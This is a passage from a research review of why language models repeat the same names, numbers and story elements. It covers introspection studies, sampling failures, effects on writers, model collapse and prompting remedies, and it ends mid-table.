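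The weights that GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used in its choices, and the correlation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.50. Fine-tuning didn't instill the random weights perfectly, so the models' choices might still have partly followed common sense, which would make their weights easier to guess. To check this, the researchers asked the original models the same questions. Those models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights, so guessing explains very little of the result.

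The reports were still far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation to about 0.75 for the other half. It also raised the correlation for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not assigned, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This gain is harder to interpret because the models' choices for new characters probably did follow common sense, so a common-sense guess would score well.

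The model's reports contained real information about a habit that nobody had described to it, but Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may have made the model more likely to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings, without any process that examines how it chooses.

### When accurate reports appear

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, which let them follow the reports during training and examine the models' internal workings. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on the choices of 100 characters.

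All the models learned to choose well, but in the main comparison only the largest began to give accurate reports of the random preferences. In a tuned version of that model, the reports became accurate much later than the choices:

| Training checkpoint | Choices compared with assigned weights | Reports compared with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. At the earlier checkpoint, the model had largely learned the habit, but anyone who trusted its description would have been badly misled. Reports from the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models were even less reliable and ended up negatively correlated with the models' choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain why.

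The researchers found a possible reason for the delay. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. When they switched off the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the accurate version depended on layers about five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version did. Perhaps a preference must be available early enough for later layers to put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report accurately when they trained all 40. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

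Atkinson and colleagues also separate accuracy from grounding, their term for a report that comes from the same process as the behavior. A model could give an accurate report through an unrelated process, much as someone might correctly guess why a stranger bought a house. In 32 matched pairs of models, they estimated which parts of the trained changes mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity score for the two patterns averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlapped too much to judge a single model, and all the preferences were simple sums of five attributes.

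Accurate reports may not always appear late. Large Gemma 4 models learned to report accurately without the same delay. The largest Qwen3 model did not show the early collapse in accuracy when it could write out its reasoning before answering, though the researchers tested this in only one training run. It is also unclear whether a habit such as naming characters Elara would behave like a preference for low ceilings.

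### Tests without special training

Fine-tuning may give a model an ability that ordinary models lack, so Song and colleagues tested 21 open models as released. They used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". They measured the model's preference between two sentences directly from the probabilities it assigned to them,

Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

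and compared this with the model's answer when asked which sentence was better or whether each was acceptable.

A model's answers and its probabilities both usually identified the grammatical sentence. But on the harder sentence pairs, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25. The answers also predicted the model's own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as a version of OLMo-2 trained from different random starting parameters. A second experiment, about which of two words should come next, gave the same result.

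This comparison with very similar models also challenges the earlier study by Binder and colleagues. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so each may predict the other poorly even if neither has any special access to its own states.

The grammar result matters for style because a model's default style also depends on the probabilities it assigns to words. A model may draw on different knowledge when it answers a question about names than when it names a character in a story. Song and colleagues caution that they found no evidence of introspection but did not show that it never occurs, and that larger commercial models might do better.

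Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined studies that had reported positive results. In one, researchers gave a model false information about a fact it had learned, such as a claim that Rome is the capital of France. They used the model's internal activity to calculate how strongly it favored Paris or Rome at different layers, then sorted the scores into three groups. They showed the model some examples with their group labels and asked it to predict the labels of others.

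Singh and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the same labels. The probe received only the model's initial numerical representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them in context. It was as accurate as the models or better:

| Model and score it had to predict | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the true answer | 46% | 50% |
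| Llama 3 70B, strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the false answer | 42% | 50% |

The probe had an advantage, since it learned from a training set drawn from 450 examples while the models saw only 30. But the test was supposed to require knowledge of the model's internal activity, and the probe shows that much of the answer can be predicted from the words alone. In a similar task from another study, Singh and colleagues removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

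They also set a higher standard for introspection, which requires a model to represent something about its own internal states, beyond using them to produce an answer. They argue that even the studies with better controls fall short of this standard, because Binder's models could have predicted their answers by running through them internally, and Plunkett's could have stored a description of their preferences during training.

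Someone who only wants to know how often a model will write about lighthouses doesn't need to settle this dispute, because an accurate stored description would serve just as well. How a model produces a report matters more when nobody can check the report, because the process is then the only reason to trust it.

### How the question changes the answer

Whether a model reports something about itself can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a numerical pattern associated with a concept, such as death or bread, to the internal activity of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the start of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept.

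When asked a plain question, the model had a 0.3% probability of answering "yes" after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document to the prompt that explained how a model might detect an injection raised these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%. But the same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen did best, at 84%, when a vaguely worded question came with meaningless filler text.

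Singh and colleagues found that models can also report injections that never happened. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that a model was obsessed with some concept, without changing its internal activity, two models often classified this as an injected thought. The models' reports may therefore have reflected a general sign that something was unusual. This can't fully explain the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. The late layers of their Qwen model often contained enough information to identify which of nine concepts they had injected, although cats and bread were never identified.

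A model's answer to a single question is poor evidence for or against a stylistic preference. If the answer is that it has no favorite names, for example, rewording the question might produce a different answer.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found that asking a model about its state can change that state. In 100 conversations with each of eight models, they asked the model after every turn to rate its happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9. They note that Anthropic uses this kind of self-report when it assesses its models' welfare. They also trained probes to measure each state from the model's internal activity.

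Even when a rating had a significant positive association with the probe's score for the preceding response, that score explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating. A score taken after the question explained 13.6%. Asking the question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last response moved it by the same amount.

Artificially shifting a model's internal activity along the measured direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But they weren't specific to the intended state, since a rating was most closely associated with the probe for the state it was supposed to measure in only nine of 32 cases. Larger models did no better, although the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

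Suppose a model writes a lighthouse story and then rates its interest as 9. On this evidence, the rating reveals little about the model's state while it was writing, let alone whether interest led it to choose the lighthouse. It also can't replace a test of choices, because a high rating doesn't show what the model would pick if it had an alternative.

### Describing variety without producing it

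A model can also describe variety very well and still fail to produce it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely. It answered 42 in 78% of the draws. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of the draws. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of the draws, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

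The researchers also gave GPT-4o exact probabilities to follow. In one task, they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, giving one answer per request. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. It evidently used the percentages to pick the more likely answer.

Jang and colleagues measured the error with total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

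where p is the distribution that the prompt asked for and q is the one that the model produced. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no answers in common. Answering A every time in the 70/30 task gives ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. For the random numbers, the extra share of 42 alone makes the distance at least 0.77.

Across five tasks with stated distributions, ordinary requests for single draws produced samples with an average distance of 0.52 from the target distribution. A perfect sampler would score roughly 0.03 to 0.06 by chance with 200 draws. Telling the model about its bias left the distance at 0.52. Asking it to follow a sampling procedure step by step lowered the distance only to 0.48, because the procedure needs a random number and the model doesn't choose that number randomly either.

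When Jang and colleagues instead asked for the whole distribution in one answer, as a list of examples or as probabilities, the distance fell to 0.03.

Raising the temperature can't close this gap. On some tasks, the natural-log probabilities of GPT-4o's two most likely answers differed by more than 14, so the first answer was over a million times as likely as the second. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature above 16.5 (14 / ln(0.7/0.3)), and OpenAI's service allows a maximum of 2.

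### How post-training widens the gap

To see where the problem arises, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, after each stage of training:

| Stage | Average distance from the stated distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 0.442 |

The base model was already an unreliable sampler, and every stage of post-training increased the error. SFT added 0.085, DPO added 0.090 and RL added 0.031. These figures don't show what each method would do alone, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced.

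Two further tests suggest that learning to follow instructions matters more than extra training as such. Qwen2.5's base model had an average distance of 0.203. A version with much more training on code had a similar distance, 0.168, but the assistant version reached 0.540. The researchers also applied the change that SFT made to OLMo-2's parameters at different strengths. In this test, the distance was 0.317 at the original strength and 0.410 at 1.25 times that strength.

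The SFT examples may contribute, if their writers often answered 42 when asked for a random number. Instructions to draw from a stated distribution are probably rarer. This is only a possible explanation, because Jang and colleagues didn't search the training data for such examples.

### A description is not self-knowledge

In the tasks with stated probabilities, the prompt gave GPT-4o the distribution, and the model only had to restate it or turn it into a list. Its near-perfect descriptions therefore don't necessarily show that it understands its own output.

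In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys as each of 100 different people, described by characteristics such as age, education and political party. When they repeated some of these requests 50 times, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 when the researchers asked the model to estimate the percentages directly.

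Here the model had to recall or infer something that wasn't in the prompt, but it described the opinion of the American public rather than its own tendency to repeat one answer. Similarly, a model might list 50 suitable names for a lighthouse keeper, with sensible percentages, and then call the keeper Elias in story after story. The list would show that the model can produce other names, which is why prompts that ask for a distribution can be useful, but it wouldn't predict what the model writes by default.

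One could test whether a model can predict its own random numbers by asking, "How often will you answer 42?" A reply of 1% would be correct if the draw were fair, but GPT-4o gives that answer 78% of the time, so its reply would be 77 percentage points too low.

### Checking a forecast about Elias

The same kind of question works for stories, as long as the researcher first decides exactly what to count. In this example, a story counts if any character in it is called Elias, and the prompt is always "Write a story". The model version, system prompt and temperature also have to stay the same.

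The researcher first asks the model for a forecast in a new conversation: "If 1,000 people each sent you the prompt 'Write a story', what percentage of the stories would have a character called Elias?" Wording can affect self-reports, so it would be sensible to ask several versions of the question many times each and record the median and spread of the answers. The researcher then samples 1,000 stories, each in its own conversation, so that neither the forecast nor an earlier story can influence them.

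If 240 of the stories have an Elias, the observed rate is 24%. The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/1,000) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points, which puts the model's long-run rate between about 21.4% and 26.6%. A forecast of 25% would agree with the count, while a forecast of 5% would be far outside the margin. With only 100 stories, the margin would be 8.4 points.

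Some models hardly ever use the name Elias, so a sample could easily contain no stories with it. The formula would then wrongly give a margin of zero, when the upper limit is actually about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 stories. The margin also covers only random sampling error. A different prompt, such as "Write a story about the sea", could have a very different rate and would need its own forecast and count.

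A correct forecast could be a lucky guess, or the model might have learned from an article that chatbots often use the name Elias. To make luck less likely, the researcher could ask for forecasts for 50 names and settings, including some that the model rarely uses, and compare them all with the counts. A second model should also forecast the first model's rates. If it is equally accurate, the forecasts don't require the first model to have any special knowledge of itself.

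Random assignment would deal with the problem of published articles more directly. Researchers could fine-tune several copies of an open model on stories with randomly chosen character names, so that Tobias was common in one copy's training set and Edwin in another's. They would ask each copy how often it used each name, then compare its answers with the names in new stories it wrote. Because the names were assigned at random, a copy could not infer its own from common sense or from an article about chatbots.

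## Effects on collections of works, on writers and on later models

Elias is a good name for a lighthouse keeper in one story, but it becomes a problem when several stories in the same book have a hero called Elias. Diversity is a property of a set of texts, as *The convergence paradox* points out, so a set can become less varied even while each text in it improves.

### Twenty stories in one book

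Suppose an editor sends a chatbot the prompt "Write a story" 20 times and publishes all the results as an anthology. Hamilton and Mimno found "Elias" in 26.5% of their generated stories. If every story in the anthology has that chance of containing the name, the expected number is

20 × 0.265 = 5.3

and the chance that none of them contains it is

(1 − 0.265)²⁰ ≈ 0.002

or 0.2%. There is a further 1.5% chance that exactly one story contains it, so about 98% of such anthologies would have Elias in at least two stories.

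The calculation assumes independent draws, which is reasonable if the editor starts a new conversation for each story. A model that writes all 20 stories in one conversation has the earlier ones as context, so it might avoid the name or keep reusing it. The calculation also assumes bare prompts, like those behind the 26.5% figure.

The least realistic assumption is the shared rate, which averages four models that differ widely. Suppose one model uses "Elias" in 90% of its stories and each of the other three uses it in 5.3%, so the average is still about 26.5%. If the editor picks one of the four at random and uses it for the whole book, the expected number of stories with Elias is still 5.3, but the chance of a book without the name rises from 0.2% to about 25%. If the editor picks the first model, about 18 of the 20 stories will contain it.

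Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured repetition without choosing a name in advance. They had 20 models write stories in four languages, each based on five pictograms. For each model they calculated the probability that two characters drawn at random have the same name,

Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of named characters. Without any attempt to reduce repetition, the average was 7.3%. It was 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

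The probability that two heroes share a name doesn't depend on the size of the collection, but a larger collection has more pairs that do. At a rate of 7.3%, about 14 of the 190 pairs in an anthology with 20 heroes would share a name. On a website with 1,000 heroes, more than 36,000 of the 499,500 pairs would.

Real people share names too, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the most common generated names with birth registers. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of generated characters and only 0.7% of births. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names was in the register's top five. The comparison rules out ordinary popularity as the explanation, but it doesn't show how varied names are in human fiction, because novelists don't name characters in proportion to births either.

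### Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez

Repeated names also appear outside fiction. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced two of them, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, to books, company websites and academic records. They began with models fine-tuned on text written by Claude, which kept mentioning a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" whatever the subject.

They then asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to invent experts, using sets of 30 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, named Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers when asked for one expert. When asked for two, it named Vasquez and Marcus Chen together in 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in up to 93% of its answers, often with a colleague called Lena Petrova. GPT models tended to use Elara Voss, a name they did not regularly pair with any other.

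Brzozowski and Chung overstate how much more often the names appear together than chance would predict. In Sonnet 4's answers about pairs, Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% and Marcus Chen in 30%, so both would appear in 18% if the model chose each name independently. They appeared together in 23%, which is only seven of 30 answers. Across all nine versions of Claude, they appeared together 26 times, about twice the 13 that independent choices would give.

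The couple was rare or absent in the 2026 versions of Claude. Brzozowski and Chung interpret this as deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but a change in the training data could have had the same effect.

They searched Google for the names. Searches for the Claude names found 515 pages, of which 460 (89%) mentioned both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in the title or description. This rate doesn't measure how common the couple is on the web, because many of the searches were for exactly those names. The couple appear as resident experts on a website about volcanoes, as the heroes of a series of thrillers on Amazon, and as satisfied customers in testimonials for several companies. Some website templates include names from the same group as placeholders, so a site owner can publish them without using a chatbot.

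The academic evidence is stronger because it doesn't rely on names alone. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journal titles that had appeared in their earlier results. They found 1,655 papers attributed to these journals. Neither journal has an entry in Crossref, the main register of scholarly publications. The papers' listed publication dates run from 2020 to 2023, but the registration system's timestamps show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026.

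Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Brzozowski and Chung emphasize that they did not search for her name, although they found the journal titles by searching for names like hers. Her name appears on only 5% of the papers. The false dates and journals are better evidence of fabrication than the author list.

On ResearchGate, a network where researchers share papers, the monthly number of pages with two of the suspicious surnames peaked at 62 in April 2026, while pages with comparable surnames that models don't favor stayed between 2 and 11 a month. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that the dates of such pages can show when particular models were in use, but the names from Claude, Gemini and GPT all began to rise in December 2025, regardless of when each model came out. The dates therefore seem to show when people started uploading this material rather than which model they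 used.

A name can suggest that a machine wrote a text, but how strongly depends on what share of similar texts are machine-written. Suppose the name Marcus Chen appears in 5% of machine-written stories and 0.1% of human ones. In a collection of 1,000 stories, half of them machine-written, about 98% of the stories with the name would be machine-written. If only 10 of the 1,000 were machine-written, the figure would be about a third. In both collections, 95% of machine-written stories wouldn't contain the name, so its absence is almost no evidence of human authorship.

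The name Marcus Chen doesn't prove that a text is machine-written, because real people have that name, and a novelist may take a name from a chatbot but write every sentence of the book. For the same reason, searches for such names can't show what share of all books or web pages is machine-written. Measuring that share would require a random sample or a platform's own records. A named expert whose supposed employer has no record of them is a stronger sign of machine writing.

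### What happens to human writers

People who take ideas from a model may also take on its defaults. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment that tested this with 293 writers in Britain. Each wrote an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group worked alone, one could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence story idea, and one could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

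Access to five ideas raised ratings of the stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness meant how suitable a story was for its audience and for publication as a book. Writers who had scored low on a test of verbal creativity gained the most, while the highest scorers gained little.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 with five. These changes are small, but the scores of the stories written without help spanned only 8.1 points. Writers with access to the model also wrote stories closer to its ideas, so they had probably kept some of its suggestions.

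Doshi and Hauser describe this as a social dilemma. Each writer gets a better rating by using the model, but if everyone does, readers get a narrower range of stories. GPT-4 received the same short request whenever a writer asked for an idea on a given topic, so the study can't show what happens when writers choose their own prompts.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by changing that request. A model wrote 300 plots while playing ten different personas, and writers who received these plots wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone. This suggests that the earlier loss of variety came at least partly from giving everyone ideas from the same prompt.

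The wider evidence still points to a loss of diversity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates that working with a model reduces the diversity of people's output by 0.86 standard deviations (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33). The estimate combines only six results, which varied considerably.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, looked at which part of the work people gave to the model. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on the first day and another on the second day, using ChatGPT 3.5 in one of three randomly assigned ways. The similarity scores compare each story with the average of the others in its group.

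| Way of working | Similarity of stories | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (first day) | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student plans, AI drafts and edits | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Student and AI share every stage | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| AI does everything, student approves | 0.779 | 0.592 |

The comparison between the three AI groups is the most reliable because students were randomly assigned to them. Stories were most alike when the model supplied the ideas and the outline. The difference between the two days' stories is weaker evidence because everyone wrote without AI first, so the second story may have differed for other reasons, such as practice.

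Even when students did all the planning, their stories were more alike than those from the first day, although the mix of genres was no narrower. One possible reason is that the embeddings also reflect style, and ChatGPT wrote all the drafts in that group.

When the model did everything, each story combined an average of 4.1 genres, compared with 3.5 without AI, but the stories tended to combine the same ones, with more fantasy, mystery and science fiction. The students who only approved the model's work received lower interest ratings for their stories than they had the day before, unlike the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study, who had used the model only for ideas.

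*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compared all-human and all-AI chains of writers, in which each writer revised the previous writer's story to make it more creative. The human chains scored 0.53 for diversity and the AI chains 0.19, but raters considered the AI stories more creative. A reader who judges one story at a time would therefore choose the AI stories, even though they are less varied as a group.

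Models may also influence how people speak. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research in which words that ChatGPT favors abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. Speakers have to produce these words themselves, whereas a rise in written text, such as that of "delves" in medical abstracts, may mean only that authors pasted in a chatbot's sentences.

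The timing fits an influence from ChatGPT but doesn't show how the words reached the speakers. The speakers may have picked them up from a chatbot, from articles edited with one, or from colleagues who already used them. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would help, although both groups now read some machine-written text.

### When models learn from models

Stories on the web can become training data for later models. If each new model is trained on the previous model's output, rare content can disappear over several generations. This is called model collapse. Mode collapse, in contrast, can happen in a single model that was never trained on another model's output.

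If one of 100 human stories has a lighthouse keeper called Ottoline, a model that matches frequencies perfectly learns to use the name 1% of the time. When it writes 100 new stories, the chance that none of them has an Ottoline is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new stories can't learn the name, so it is lost. If the name does appear, it can be lost the same way in the next round.

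Common names last longer, but overall variety still falls. If variety is measured as the chance that two random stories use different names, each round multiplies it by 1 − 1/n on average, where n is the number of stories. With 100 stories per round, half the variety is gone after 69 rounds. With a million, that takes about 693,000 rounds, so sampling error alone causes collapse very slowly in a large dataset. A name that occurs only once still has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, however large the dataset is.

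Real models also make other errors. If each generation lost 8% of its variety, roughly the shortfall Wu and Farnia measured in two model families, half would be gone after about eight generations.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when each new batch of data replaces the old one. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate the result for a simple model, a bell curve. In each round, the learner estimates a new mean and spread from n numbers drawn from the previous curve. The spread eventually shrinks to zero while the mean drifts away from its original value.

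Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied the alternative of keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to it. In the example with 100 stories, the original one about Ottoline then stays in the collection. Her share may fall, but never to zero. For the bell curve, Qiao and colleagues cite a proof by Kazdan and colleagues that the average variance settles at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

times its original value. With 100 numbers per round, this is 98.4%, no matter how many rounds follow.

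### Selection can undo the protection

The proof assumes that the new data is a fair sample of the model's output. In practice, people and programs often choose which outputs to keep. Qiao and colleagues show that if every round keeps only the numbers closest to a fixed target, the spread shrinks to zero even when all the earlier data remains.

Lighthouses can illustrate why. Suppose that 10% of an original set of human stories have a lighthouse, and that each model matches its training data perfectly. A judge is twice as likely to keep a lighthouse story as any other, and each round produces a new set of kept stories as large as the original. If p is the share of lighthouse stories in the training data, their share among the kept stories is

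2p / (1 + p)

The table shows the share of lighthouse stories in the training data after several rounds, ignoring random variation.

| Rounds | Replace old data, biased judge | Add to old data, no judge | Add to old data, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 10% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 69% |

Keeping the human stories slows the change but doesn't stop it, because they make up a smaller share of the data every round. They are about 9% of the total after 10 rounds and about 1% after 100. Without a judge, this dilution does little harm, because the new stories have the same proportions as the old ones.

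In Qiao and colleagues' analysis, variance falls roughly as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then more slowly. They had in mind organizations such as hospitals and banks, which can check synthetic data only against their own limited records. A hospital that sees few young patients, for example, might reject realistic records of young people as unusual. The same mathematics can describe a judge who prefers a certain kind of story, as long as the preference stays fixed and favors a single target.

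### How close this is to actual training

People keep adding new text to the web, so complete replacement poorly describes pretraining for a model such as Olmo 3. The web also contains machine-written pages, but nobody knows their exact share, and it probably varies a lot by subject.

Biased selection is a more realistic concern because developers filter their data. Olmo 3's quality score for web pages, for instance, may favor text that resembles a chatbot's. But a score applied across many subjects is much less restrictive than a single target.

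Supervised fine-tuning is closer to replacement, as when Olmo 3 was trained on machine-written answers or OpenAI reused answers full of goblins. But each new assistant normally starts from a base model that has learned from a great deal of human text. A rare name could therefore vanish from the assistant's usual stories while the model still gives it some probability in other contexts. In the bell-curve experiments, by contrast, a lost value is gone from everything the learner has.

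The name Elara may be an example of chatbot output entering later models' training data through the web. It is about 37 times as common in the web fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining data as in the Reddit stories that Hamilton and Mimno checked. Chatbots may have written some of the stories that mention it, but Elara is also a moon of Jupiter, and some of the pages may not be fiction. Dating the pages would help to separate these explanations, because a rise that began only after chatbots became common would suggest machine-written stories.

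## Tested ways to widen the range of output

Researchers have tried to make models' output more varied by changing the prompt, tracking what a model has already written, editing its parameters, and training it differently. Anyone can change a prompt, but the other methods require programming or access to the model itself.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who blame mode collapse partly on judges' preference for familiar text, proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. It has three steps:

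1. Ask the model for five answers to the same request, each with a numerical probability.
2. Tell it to sample them from the full range of possible answers, or only from unusual ones with probabilities below 0.10.
3. Draw one of the five, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

Dice or a short program should make the draw, because models are poor at choosing randomly.

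Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is one particular joke for "Tell me a joke" but a range of jokes for a request for jokes with probabilities. In one example, a model asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote three in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

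Tests of the method covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. The average embedding distance between answers was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large as with direct requests. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones from the same response in its context, which might explain the extra variety. But if the 30 answers came from six requests for five, 375 of the 435 possible pairs were from different requests, so the result should also hold for someone who keeps only one answer from each request.

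People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five at once. For stories, it came almost entirely from adding the probabilities.

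A later test found less benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the possible answers a model gave to simple, open-ended questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for many answers covered 92.8% of the possible ones, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. The original prompt puts its instructions in the system prompt. When the plain request was put there too, it covered only 76.3%, so the position of the instructions seems to have mattered more than the probabilities. The test didn't include stories, for which the probabilities had helped most.

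Verbalized sampling has a mixed effect on quality. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, its poems scored about the same as poems from other methods. But Zhang and colleagues report that the basic version lowered quality, especially in smaller models. Versions that had the model reason first or spread the requests over several turns avoided this loss in larger models. The method also takes more computation, since a user who wants one story has to generate five.

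### Why raising the temperature does little

Raising the temperature is easier, but it does little when one option has nearly all the probability. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 lowered Elias's share only from 99% to about 91%.

The higher temperature also affects every other word. Suppose that each token in a 500-token story has a 0.1% chance of being unsuitable, with the rest of the probability on one suitable token. At a temperature of 1, a story has an average of 0.5 unsuitable tokens. At 2, the chance for each token rises to about 3%, and the average to about 15. A new prompt can change the odds for the name without making unsuitable tokens more likely in the rest of the story.

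Zhang and colleagues tested two models at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 and found that verbalized sampling gave a better combination of variety and quality than direct requests. Users can also raise the temperature when they use verbalized sampling.

### What happens when a prompt bans names

Verbalized sampling keeps no record of earlier requests, so a website that publishes thousands of stories could still give too many heroes the same name, such as Elara. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared eight ways of reducing this repetition, using 44,782 stories from 20 models. Without any remedy, the probability that two randomly chosen characters shared a name averaged 7.3%.

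They split this probability between names that made up at least 2% of a model's characters before the remedy and all other names. A remedy that removes repetition should leave both parts low, but one that only replaces the old common names with new ones will raise the second part.

One remedy was to give each model a list of its own 20 most common names and tell it not to use them. Repetition from those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while repetition from other names rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. The ban greatly reduced repetition on average but also created new favorites. The table shows how many characters had each model's most common name in about 200 stories.

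| Model | Before the ban | After the ban | Chance of a shared name, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Elias, 75 | Zorion and Thalric, 19 each | 18.8%, 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara, 74 | Zog, 30 | 15.1%, 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber, 68 | Hemlock, 44 | 9.1%, 3.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias, 30 | Veyra, 42 | 3.2%, 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no name above 4 | Zorvath, 78 | 2.8%, 8.1% |

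After the ban, Ministral used Veyra more often than it had used Elias, although its names became more varied overall. Llama rarely named its characters before the ban, so its starting figure is based on only about 30 named characters. The list of forbidden names may have implied that characters should have names. In a smaller example of the same kind of replacement, GPT-4o switched from 42 to 37 when a prompt ruled out 42.

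The ban also led to more invented names. In English stories, the share of characters whose names appeared in the American birth register fell from 52% to 20%, and in German stories the share fell from 43% to 9%. An invented name like Zog may suit a fantasy story, but it is odd in a realistic one.

### Keeping count across stories

Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own method, speculative naming, checks each new story against a running count of names. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A program scores each name by its share of the model's usual output or its share of the current collection, whichever is larger. It then chooses set i with probability

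P(i) ∝ pᵢ · exp(−λ · sᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model stated, sᵢ is the sum of the scores of the names in the set, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two sets, one containing Elara with a stated probability of 80% and a score of 0.2, the other with a stated probability of 20% and a score of 0. With λ = 10, the chance of choosing Elara falls from 80% to 35%. A strict version rejects any name with a score of 2% or more, unless every set contains one.

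The table compares the main methods. The reviewer is a second step that checks names against a database and requests a rewrite if a name is too common.

| Method | Change in chance of a shared name | Most common name's share | English names in birth register | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | none | 20.9% | 52% | 1× |
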